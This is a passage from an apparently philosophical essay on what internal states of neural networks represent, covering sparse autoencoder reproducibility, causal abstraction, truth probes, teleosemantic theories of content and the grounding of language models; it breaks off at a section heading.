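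Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training further sparse autoencoders on the latents' directions. One latent, which they labelled "Einstein", broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence that the latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The same parts would fit Max Planck equally well, and the further autoencoders also have a sparsity penalty, so the parts they find may not be the real ones either.

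Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. For now, they recommend trying several sizes of autoencoder and using whichever suits the task.

#### Different runs, different directions

The remaining property is uniqueness. A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the autoencoder finds the network's real parts, it should find mostly the same ones when the seed changes.

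Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on several language models. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, and then paired up the latents to make them as similar as possible overall. Their measure was cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder weights as when they compared decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

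The two runs shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which text would activate it. The latent paired with it in the other run was almost unrelated to it. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss such a latent.

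These percentages depend heavily on the settings. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents recurred. We therefore can't treat the 30% figure as the share of latents that are real. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder divides the activation space in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

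Two runs can also find the same larger structure but describe it with different directions. Suppose a network encodes the weekdays on a circle. One autoencoder might describe the circle's plane with three directions 120° apart, and another with three directions halfway between those. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane, but no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two runs would share nothing, even though both found the same plane.

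In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) conducted a large study of autoencoder latents across different models, layers and types of autoencoder. The latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. The researchers also used artificial data with known features to show that different runs could recover the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

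This makes the results of sparse autoencoders look less arbitrary. Researchers could treat a recurring subspace as the candidate vehicle and be cautious about interpreting the individual directions within it. But recurrence alone doesn't show that a vehicle is real. If the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent, that latent might appear with every seed.

Being able to describe what a latent responds to also doesn't show that the network has learned to represent it. Even an untrained network's activations carry information about the words it receives, so a latent found in them might respond to a recognisable kind of text. Researchers can check for this by running the same method on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes.

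### How any network can fit any algorithm

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders look for parts of the network first and interpret them later. Those who use causal abstraction start with an algorithm, look for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables, and test the match by swapping states between runs.

Since the variables may not line up with single units, researchers first convert a layer's activations h into new coordinates, using a reversible function φ called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates and then use φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. In the two-unit example, a suitable map is

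φ(h₁, h₂) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2)

which gives x and y separate coordinates. Most researchers allow only linear maps like this one, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen without that restriction. They proved that any network would then implement any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
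- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables; and
- the network solves the task.

These aren't very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second is almost certainly true of transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all of their possible outputs.

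Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can itself compute the algorithm's variable. The activations identify the input, so φ can calculate the variable's value for that input and store it in one of the new coordinates. When someone swaps that coordinate, φ⁻¹ can map the result to activations that make the later layers give the predicted answer. In the example of adding three numbers, swaps could show whether a network added the first two numbers first or the last two, but if φ is unrestricted, both hypotheses could pass every test.

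Powerful probes raised the same problem, and a powerful alignment map brings it back even for interventions.

#### Networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps, since a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, but with non-linear maps the difference disappeared. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer represented whether each pair matched. The most complex maps predicted the effects of swaps more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights.

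They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks whether the first or second person named is the giver, and answers with the other name. The two smallest Pythia models they tested never learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size.

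These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model doesn't behave as though it represents who is giving the mango, so it would be absurd to explain its behaviour by saying that it does, and the map must have supplied what the model lacked.

### Which mappings should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but are inclined to say that the network really implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. They add that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation.

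They illustrate the difference with a small circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. One part computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part computes whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this by checking whether the two computed values agree. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. So there is a mapping on which the circuit checks each pair and then compares the answers. But to intervene on the recovered value, we would have to change how parts of the circuit compute their outputs, instead of just changing their values. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't use that algorithm.

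One way to exclude such cases is to allow only linear maps. This restriction is reasonable because later units can easily read linearly encoded information. In the mango experiment, the success of linear maps also followed the model's performance during training fairly closely, whereas complex maps succeeded from the start. But linearity is a hypothesis about how networks encode information. If we make it part of the definition of representation, we rule out the recurrent networks' encoding of symbols and positions without looking at the evidence. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't fully solve the problem, because they sometimes did better at predicting the effects of swaps than the model did at the task.

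Some philosophers would instead require the parts to be natural in some deeper sense. This would exclude strange constructions, but researchers would need an account of naturalness that they can apply to a list of activations. Without one, they may call a part natural just because it is the kind they expected to find.

We could also require the parts to have the right content according to an independent theory of what they represent, which might well narrow the choice. But if a state has its content because of its causal role, as many theories claim, the requirement would be circular, because we would need to know which parts have causal roles before we could say what they represent.

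Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If she represents sameness, she should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but still fails, we should say at most that she represents sameness within a limited range.

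This restriction seems the most principled, because it follows from the purpose of the explanation and a mapping can fail to meet it. For example, when Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, it did badly on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

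But the test has to be demanding. Geiger and colleagues suggest that Sutter's complex maps were strikingly hard to learn, which would make the theorem less worrying in practice. In the task with pairs of objects, that was true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but not of the other two. The maps for untrained networks also worked on test examples that weren't used to train the maps, and failed only when the names were new. Researchers therefore need to test a mapping on inputs that differ in kind from the ones they used to find it. They have to judge how different those inputs should be based on what they want to explain, but after that, the result doesn't depend on what they hoped to find.

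### One decomposition or several?

One could respond to these problems by continuing to look for the single correct way to divide up a network. A practical reason to do so is that, as Paulo and Belrose note, some researchers hope to list all of a model's features so that they can check, for example, that it will never lie. An incomplete list wouldn't support that guarantee, even if it were useful for other purposes. The results from sparse autoencoders give no reason to think that researchers are close to a complete list, though they don't show that the search is hopeless, since they might reflect the faults of one tool.

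Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts, because no level of mechanism is privileged. Researchers might divide a network differently depending on whether they want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

This seems right for descriptions at different levels. "Einstein" and "scientist" could both be useful units, just as biologists can study both organs and cells. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seeds are a harder case, because they describe the same layer at the same level. If they differ only in how they divide up a shared plane, both descriptions can be acceptable, but if they imply different effects for the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

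Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, defends another kind of pluralism, on which a single network can contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. In a transformer, both directions in activation space and distances between activation vectors can carry content. Some vehicles are like arbitrary names. In some tokenisation methods, for example, the number for a word needn't have any meaningful relation to the numbers for similar words. Others are more like points on a map, where the relations between the points correspond to relations between the things they represent.

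Mallory adds that relations between vehicles represent relations between things only if the network has operations that use those relations. A transformer's attention heads use them by taking dot products between vectors, so information in the distances between vectors can affect what the model does. A simple recurrent network compresses everything into one vector and has no operation that compares separate vectors in this way. Its states might have the same geometry, but that alone wouldn't make the geometry a vehicle.

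This suggests a way to limit the choice of parts without requiring every vehicle to be a direction. Researchers can examine which operations the architecture performs and what kinds of pattern those operations can use. That wouldn't tell them which direction or distance represents what, so they would still need interventions and tests on new inputs. But it would count against an alignment map whose coordinates have no connection to any pattern those operations could use.

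### Could only the whole network represent?

Perhaps no part of a network represents anything, and only the network as a whole does. Duede argues for something close to this in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), but only about networks as scientific models of a target, such as a material or a fluid. He grants that their internal states are representations in the functional sense used in neuroscience.

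Duede thinks that deep networks, as scientific models, represent their targets in a highly idealised way. Their inputs and outputs stand for real quantities, but scientists have no good reason to think that the units and layers in between correspond to individual aspects of the target. He compares them to highly idealised models in physics, such as simulations that treat a fluid as points on a grid. These simulations can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of.

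One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, a measure of the energy involved in forming them. Its developers reported that its first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers represented interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they needed to show that the layers represent such things at all, but instead assumed it.

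He also considers, but doesn't endorse, the view that every unit helps to represent everything, so that only the entire function can represent any particular content. He argues that if this were true, we would have even less reason to assign contents to single units, because retraining the network or adjusting one weight could change what every unit does.

The two-unit example shows that his doubts about units are well founded, but they don't automatically extend to directions or subspaces. Single units can change between training runs even if the encoding is stable, because each run may use different axes. Othello-GPT is also a counterexample to any general claim that a network's parts never correspond to parts of its target. It has a direction for each square, and researchers can change the encoded state of one square at a time.

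However, those researchers already knew what an Othello board looks like, so they could check whether the network's states matched it. Duede's warning is most convincing when scientists hope to discover an unknown mechanism by looking inside a network, because they have nothing comparable to check against. The transformer that predicted the planets' paths but gave nonsensical forces shows how wrong they could be to infer from accurate predictions that a network had found the mechanism.

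## What settles what a state represents, and does training supply it?

After researchers find a state that a network uses, they still have to work out what it represents. They can see which inputs activate it and how it affects the output. But a representation can be wrong, and these causes and effects alone don't determine which activations count as mistakes.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose a unit in an image network fires whenever a photograph contains a dog, and also for foxes at dusk but not in daylight. As with the frog's response to flies and bees, one could say that the unit represents dogs and misrepresents the foxes, or that it represents "dog or fox at dusk" and makes no error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

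Measuring the correlations more carefully doesn't help. Suppose a test set has 400 photographs of dogs, 100 of foxes at dusk and 500 of other things. The unit fires for exactly the first two groups, so it carries 1 bit of information about "dog or fox at dusk" and only about 0.61 bits about "dog". If we always chose the content with the most mutual information, we would choose the disjunction. Adding a unit's apparent mistakes to its content always improves the correlation, so we would do this for every unit, and no unit would ever be wrong.

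Interventions don't settle the question either. If switching the unit on makes the network answer "dog", then the later layers treat dogs and dusk foxes alike, which fits both descriptions. The label "dog" doesn't settle it, because the developers chose that label and the network would work the same way if they had called it "class 37".

The unit might also represent something causally closer to the network than dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that several things lie on the causal path from a dog to activity in someone's brain, such as the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. For an image network, a pattern of pixels plays a similar role. If the unit represents that pattern, its response to the dusk fox is correct, because the pattern is in the image.

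*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* summarises Fodor's own solution, which is that the mistaken causal connection depends on the correct one, but not vice versa. A mule with painted stripes can make someone think of a zebra only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still do so even if painted mules didn't. Perhaps dusk foxes likewise activate the dog unit only because dogs do. Further training would support this if it could make the unit stop firing for dusk foxes while still firing for dogs, but not the reverse. However, there is little reason to expect this result, since an algorithm that can adjust every weight could probably break either connection and keep the other.

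The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed that a state represents whatever it correlates with under optimal conditions. But we can't say which conditions are optimal until we know what the unit is for. Dusk might not be optimal for recognising dogs, yet a network in a wildlife camera might be used mostly at dusk.

### Did the probes find truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes had a similar problem. They were trained on statements that, Yetman reports, came from six labelled datasets, and they did much worse on negated versions of those statements. They still did badly on one set of negated statements after training on all the plain statements and some other negated ones.

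A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the activations contain two numbers. The first, u, is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, v, is +1 if the statement would be true without the word "not", and −1 otherwise.

| Statement | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 |

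A probe trained only on plain statements can't distinguish u from v. If it relies on v, it will misclassify every negated statement. If it adds u and v, it will get 0 for every negated statement and do no better than chance. So such a probe can fail even if the network has a state that tracks truth. The probes trained on some negated statements had a better chance of finding u, so their failure is stronger evidence that the network has no such state. But LLaMA is much weaker than current models, and the result doesn't show whether those have a state like u.

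Yetman thinks this is the same difficulty as BERT's reliance on shared words. He gives two reasons to keep using probes. If every probe fails, we have good but not conclusive evidence that the activations carry no information about truth or anything correlated with it. If one succeeds, the activations do carry information about truth, even if only indirectly. He compares this with V1, an early visual area of the brain. Its neurons respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

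This is a good defence of using probes to find information. But the comparison with V1 assumes an answer to Fodor's question. We would need to know why those neurons are about objects rather than light on the retina, given that they correlate better with the light.

### Getting content from function

According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on what it is for. In Ruth Millikan's version, a mechanism's function is whatever earlier mechanisms of its kind did that explains why natural selection kept them. To find a state's content, we look at how the rest of the organism uses it and identify what normally had to be true for that use to succeed.

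This allows a state to be wrong most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of prey animals, which may often flee when there is no predator because a false alarm is much less dangerous than missing a predator. Suppose missing a predator is 100 times as bad for an animal as a false alarm. The animal should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is more than about 1%. A state that triggers flight at that threshold could be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still have the function of detecting predators. If we went by correlation alone, we might say that it represents rustling leaves instead.

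For the dog unit, the result depends on the training data. Suppose the data included a few foxes at dusk, labelled "fox". Firing for dogs lowered the loss and firing for foxes raised it, so training shaped the unit to fire for dogs. The unit therefore represents dogs, and its firing for foxes is an error that training failed to remove. If the labellers had mistaken those foxes for dogs, firing for them would also have lowered the loss, and the unit's function would include them. If the training data contained no foxes at dusk, the unit's history would give no reason to choose "dog" over "dog or fox at dusk" as what it represents.

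On Fred Dretske's version, a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of a learning period. This gives a different result for the dog unit. On Dretske's strict notion of information, the unit carries the information that a dog is present only if it never fires without one. If dusk foxes activated it throughout training, it never carried that information, so it can't have come to represent dogs. If training included no dusk foxes, it did carry the information, and a fox that activates it later causes an error. One could object that a dusk fox would have activated the unit during training if anyone had shown it one, and that it seems odd for the unit's content to depend on whether anyone did.

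Dretske's theory also requires a point at which learning ends. That point is hard to identify in an animal but easy to identify in a network whose developers have fixed its weights.

Even if function determines content, that content can only be as precise as the differences that mattered in the past. This makes it hard to settle whether a state in a frog's brain represents food or small moving objects, since the two almost always occurred together when the state evolved. Karen Neander, writing about toads, argues that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things because its function is to respond to them.

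On Nicholas Shea's broader theory, a state can get its function from learning or design as well as from evolution, provided that the state reliably contributes to successful behaviour and that this success helps to stabilise the behaviour. A person who learns to read X-rays therefore has states that represent fractures, even though humans did not evolve to detect fractures on film.

### Swampman

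In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman walks and talks exactly as the person would. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a theory like Millikan's, its states have no functions and represent nothing.

Similarly, suppose a program that fills a file with random numbers happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained dog network. The two networks would give the same output for every photograph and the same result under every probe or intervention. On a historical theory, though, only the trained network misrepresents the dusk fox.

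History, then, determines whether a response counts as an error and explains why the state responds as it does, but it makes no difference to what we could predict about the network's future outputs. Some people reject historical theories for this reason, since we usually posit representations to explain and predict behaviour. A defender can reply that we also want to explain why a network has a certain state, and that the swamp network's state would be a coincidence. A strange verdict about a swamp network is also not a very serious problem, since nobody will ever come across one.

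Historical theories are more useful for ordinary untrained networks. With a complex enough alignment map, researchers could make such a network seem to track who was giving someone a mango. On a historical theory, no state of the network represents the giver, however well the map fits, because none has been through a process that could give it the function of tracking the giver.

Shea's view lies between the two extremes. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks it acquires some as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. A swamp network with fixed weights couldn't learn in the usual way, but it might still acquire functions if people kept using it because it worked. Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give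 a model functions that last only while it responds to that prompt.

### Is gradient descent the right kind of history?

Natural selection requires variation, a tendency for some variants to survive better than others, and copying. Gradient descent differs from natural selection in all three respects.

Organisms in a population vary partly because of random mutations, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network without building alternatives to it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard the randomness of mutation as the main difference, but don't think it matters. They argue that natural selection and gradient descent are both optimisation processes, and that each provides a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

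They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts, whether or not the original mutations were random. But optimisation alone isn't enough. A ball rolling down a hill reduces its potential energy, and this doesn't give any part of the ball a function. Whether a part of a system has a function depends on whether it is the way it is because of what it did.

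Gradient descent can meet this requirement. Suppose the dog unit has activation a and affects the network's answer through a weight w. Let p be the probability that the network gives to "dog", and let y be 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 if it isn't. With a standard loss function, each photograph changes the weight as follows:

w ← w − η(p − y)a

If a is 2, p is 0.6 and η is 0.1, a photograph of a dog increases w by 0.08 and a photograph of a fox at dusk reduces it by 0.12. A photograph that doesn't activate the unit leaves w unchanged. If there are a hundred dogs for every fox at dusk, the connection will grow stronger overall. It ends up strong because the unit was active when there were dogs, which is the kind of explanation a function requires.

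Training doesn't strengthen every state in a network for the information it carries. Some weights hardly change from their random starting values, and some states are side effects of changes that lowered the loss for other reasons. A probe could find information in such a state even though the information played no part in the state's development. To support a claim about function, researchers could use saved copies of the network from different stages of training to check whether the state helped to lower the loss as it developed.

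Gradient descent repeatedly changes the same network and makes no copies. If a trait has a function only when a series of ancestors passed it on, gradient descent can't supply functions. Developers do copy networks and discard the worse ones, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think one can argue that language models undergo selection at least as much as other human artefacts do. But developers choose between whole models, so their choices can't easily explain the function of one unit among millions.

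Animal learning is a better comparison. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on, and gradually learns to press only then. This doesn't require offspring, because the rat's brain changes in response to the results of its own behaviour, much as a network changes in response to errors in its own output.

The rat's learning still differs from the network's training in two ways, but neither seems decisive. First, the rat has to try things, and the food indicates only that something worked, while the training algorithm usually has the correct answer and can calculate a separate adjustment for each weight. Second, food keeps the rat alive, whereas a low loss does nothing for the network. But a child can learn to tell oaks from elms because a teacher corrects her, even if her survival never depends on it, and we would still say that she can mistake an elm for an oak. If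 learning gives her states their functions, it's hard to see why gradient descent couldn't do the same for a network's states.

#### Which functions does training supply?

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that it is unclear whether language models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but think that learning may be enough. They are more concerned about whether learning provides the right kind of function. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on what the text says next. For example, if a web page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Sydney" has done what its training rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to later stages of training, mainly fine-tuning on human feedback, for functions that concern the world.

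This may explain why the truth probes failed. A state that tracked what people tend to write would often lower the loss more than one that tracked the truth, so training on prediction alone might not favour a general representation of truth.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Some internal grasp of physics, for instance, would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. This seems right as a general point, because a part's function can differ from the standard that shaped the whole system. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, for example, but the function of eyes is still to see.

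However, the general point doesn't show that any particular state has such a function. We would need evidence that the state lowered the loss by tracking what it is said to represent, rather than just a pattern of words that usually accompanies it. This evidence is easier to get for Othello-GPT than for a model of ordinary text. The network's encoding of the board makes its predictions more accurate because the encoding matches the positions of the discs, which determine the legal moves.

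### Do theories of content assume what they should explain?

Teleosemantics might also face a more basic problem. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system first comes to represent anything, and argues that the main existing theories can't explain this without assuming it has already happened.

Wu counts a state as a representation only if it stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can misrepresent. Merely carrying information or encoding statistical patterns is not enough. Wu examines five approaches, including teleosemantics, and argues that each one's account of the first representation relies on a concept that applies only to systems that already represent.

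Wu accepts that natural selection has nothing to do with representation, and that a mechanism can have a biological function without anyone interpreting it. Wu objects to the requirement in teleosemantics that the rest of the organism use the state. If selection favours states because they guide behaviour, Wu says, the organism must already be organised to use them as guiding representations. Any explanation of how it acquired that organisation will assume an earlier representational ability, which also needs explaining. Saying that the ability is innate raises the same question about evolution.

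All theories leave something unexplained, but Wu argues that this case is different. Geneticists could use genes to explain inheritance before anyone understood the chemistry of genes, because they weren't trying to explain the existence of genes. Explaining the first representation by appealing to a system that already represents would be more like explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

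We can test this argument on the dog unit. Before training, the weights are random. The unit happens to respond slightly more to dogs than to other things, and a random connection links it to the output. Gradient descent strengthens that connection because the unit's activation correlates with the label "dog". By the end of training, the network's answers depend on the unit because the unit responded to dogs. We can explain this in terms of activations, weights, correlations and a loss, without assuming that the network already represents anything.

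Wu requires only that a successful theory not assume representations in the system itself before the transition, so the theory can allow that the labels came from people, who can already represent dogs. Evolution also provides cases without labels. Suppose a mutation in a single-celled organism connects a light-sensitive molecule to the parts that make it swim. If cells that swim towards light leave more offspring, the connection will spread. Through selection, it acquires a function it didn't have when it first appeared.

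Wu's argument seems to go wrong in the step from "use" to "use as a representation". Teleosemantics requires other parts of the system to respond to the state in ways that contribute to success, but those parts don't have to treat it as a representation beforehand. By Wu's own formal definition, a concept is objectionable only if it presupposes a representational feature that the explanation can't derive from non-representational ones. A causal connection with a history of selection presupposes no such feature. The argument works only if we count organised use as representational from the start, which a teleosemantic theorist would deny.

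Wu answers similar objections by saying that describing how certain physical states arose doesn't explain why they count as representations. A teleosemantic theorist will respond that to represent is simply to have this kind of function and use. We might reject that response, perhaps because of Swampman, but then our objection would be that the theory is false, not that it is circular.

Another possible reply depends on the requirement that a misrepresentation be a failure "within the system's own organization", not merely in an observer's judgement. If this means that the system must be able to detect its own errors, most networks don't meet it, because a separate program calculates the loss during training and usually nothing calculates it afterwards. But a toad that snaps at a pellet might not detect its error either, and teleosemantics is supposed to cover toads. If the requirement means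 only that facts about the system must determine what counts as failure, a function can meet it.

Wu is right that theories of content rarely explain when representation begins. Training changes a network in many tiny steps, so it would be arbitrary to say that the dog unit represented nothing after step 9,999 and dogs after step 10,000. The most natural response is that representation has no sharp beginning, just as no sharp line separates birds from their ancestors.

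Wu also suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that language models may have statistical encodings and no representations in the stronger sense. A system with real representations should follow content rather than statistical patterns when the two conflict, and Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did badly at this. Those studies tested behaviour, and the models were much weaker than current ones. The edits to Othello-GPT's encoded board worked even for impossible positions, which is evidence against Wu's suggestion, at least for a small network.

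### Error as departure from an algorithm

Someone who doesn't want content to depend on history could try to get error conditions from the algorithm a network implements. Geiger and colleagues hold that what a state represents depends partly on that algorithm. Their definition requires the algorithm to match the network exactly, but if we relaxed this requirement, we could say that a network that nearly implements an algorithm misrepresents something when it departs from that algorithm.

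Consider a small network, adapted from one of theirs, that should answer "same" if the numbers match in both of two pairs or in neither. The network first computes the difference within each pair, d = |x₁ − x₂| and e = |x₃ − x₄|. It then computes

y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

and answers "same" if y is 0 and "different" otherwise. For (3, 3) and (5, 7), y is 0.02 and the answer is "different". For (3, 4) and (5, 7), y is 0 and the answer is "same". Both answers are correct. But for (3, 3.01) and (5, 10), y is about 0.03, so the network answers "different" even though neither pair matches.

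The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. The network departs from it only when neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other. We might say that in those cases the network misrepresents the closer pair as matching. That description would be just as true if the weights had come from a random number generator.

However, the network perfectly implements a different algorithm, which answers "different" if one difference is more than 199 times the other, and "same" if not. Relative to that algorithm, it never makes a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with "match or relatively close" in place of "dog or fox at dusk". We need a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits the network less well. Simplicity might help in other cases, but the rule about 199 is not much more complicated. The best reason is that the network's function is to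 compare matches.

Even if we choose the obvious algorithm, it may not be clear which state is wrong. The network correctly computes a difference of 0.01 for the pair (3, 3.01). It goes wrong only when it combines this with a much larger difference, so we could equally say that the state is accurate and the network misuses it. Comparing a network with an algorithm is a good way to find where the network goes wrong, but only once we know what it should be doing.

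### Naming what a network has learned

Researchers usually label a state by looking at what activates it, and rarely start from a theory of function. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this labeling always involves human interpretation.

One of his examples is an image network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers reported that it had learned the concept "airplane" along the way, because the parts of images that most activated one of its units matched the parts that another program had labelled as planes. But that program has a fixed list of labels, so if the unit responds to something that isn't on the list, the method will still return the closest label. We could avoid this by having people look at the images instead, but where they see a plane, the network might be detecting a shiny tube with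 horizontal bars.

In another method, researchers define a concept with their own examples and counterexamples, then look for a matching direction in the network's activations. Räz thinks this reduces the problem, since there is no fixed list, but any set of examples will still fit more than one concept. He recommends combining several methods and using artificial images. For instance, researchers could make pictures of dull planes without windows and of shiny tubes without wings to see which activate the unit.

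Tests like these can rule out many descriptions, though never all. Researchers have to interpret the state, but it can have its content before they do. Hearts pumped blood before anyone described them as pumps, and if training gave the unit the function of detecting planes, it had that function before anyone looked. But if planes and shiny tubes always appeared together in the training images, the unit's history may not support one description over the other. Researchers would then do better to report both than to call the unit a plane detector.

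## Do language models represent the world or only text?

The dog unit's training photographs showed dogs, so it was easy to say what the unit might have the function of tracking. A language model trained on text is connected to dogs only through what people wrote about them, and people wrote about dragons too. So even if the model's states represent something, they might represent patterns in human writing rather than the things people wrote about.

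If language models represent only text, many explanations of them would need rewording. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside a Claude model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. One could predict this from the fact that ants have six legs, or from the fact that people write that they do. The two explanations work equally well as long as people write the truth. If everyone wrote that ants had eight legs, a state that led the model to answer "8" would be wrong about ants but right about what people write. This matters for detecting a model's false statements from its internal states, because a state that tracks what people write can't reveal a falsehood that everyone repeats.

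The best-known version of the worry that language models represent only text is a thought experiment from Bender and Koller (2020). Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" to coconuts, so its replies seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

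Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at questions about objects it had never seen, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But a plausible answer doesn't show that anything inside the model is about coconuts.

### The Vector Grounding Problem

Grounding is whatever connects an internal state to the thing in the world it is about. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. That person could look up every word without finding out what any of them refers to.

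Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but vectors that stand only for relations between tokens seem no more connected to the world than symbols are. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the Vector Grounding Problem. They think the debate has suffered because people use "grounding" to mean five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
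|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the others connect representations to more representations. An internal image of a dog helps only if something already makes the image about dogs. Relations between words don't help enough either, since countless sets of words could fit together equally well, and something has to determine which set fits our world. (Words such as "and" may be an exception, because their role in reasoning could be all there is to their meaning.)

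Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own solution on two requirements that most theories of content share. A state must carry information about what it represents, and its history must have given it the function of carrying that information.

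### Information that passes through other people

A language model can meet the first requirement only indirectly. Dogs affect people, people write about dogs, and their writing affects the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is enough, because people rely on indirect connections too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. An anonymous speaker in the blog dialogue *Vector Grounding?* (2023) compares language models to blind people, who learn a great deal about the visible world from what sighted people say.

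These comparisons show that some representations can depend on testimony, but not that all of a system's representations can. Someone who reads about uranium has probably handled other metals, and a blind person can touch and hear many of the things that sighted people describe. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models differ substantially from the biological case in depending completely on other people.

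A further difficulty is that people often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is near the writer (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*).

However, text can carry information about what things are like even when it contains little information about where they are. People write that coconuts have hard shells because they do. If the shells were soft, people would have written something else, and a model trained on their writing would have different internal states.

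The information requirement therefore seems fairly easy to meet, perhaps too easy. The same states also carry information about what writers believe and which words they put together. Whether a state is about coconuts or about writing depends on the second requirement.

### Can human feedback connect a model to the world?

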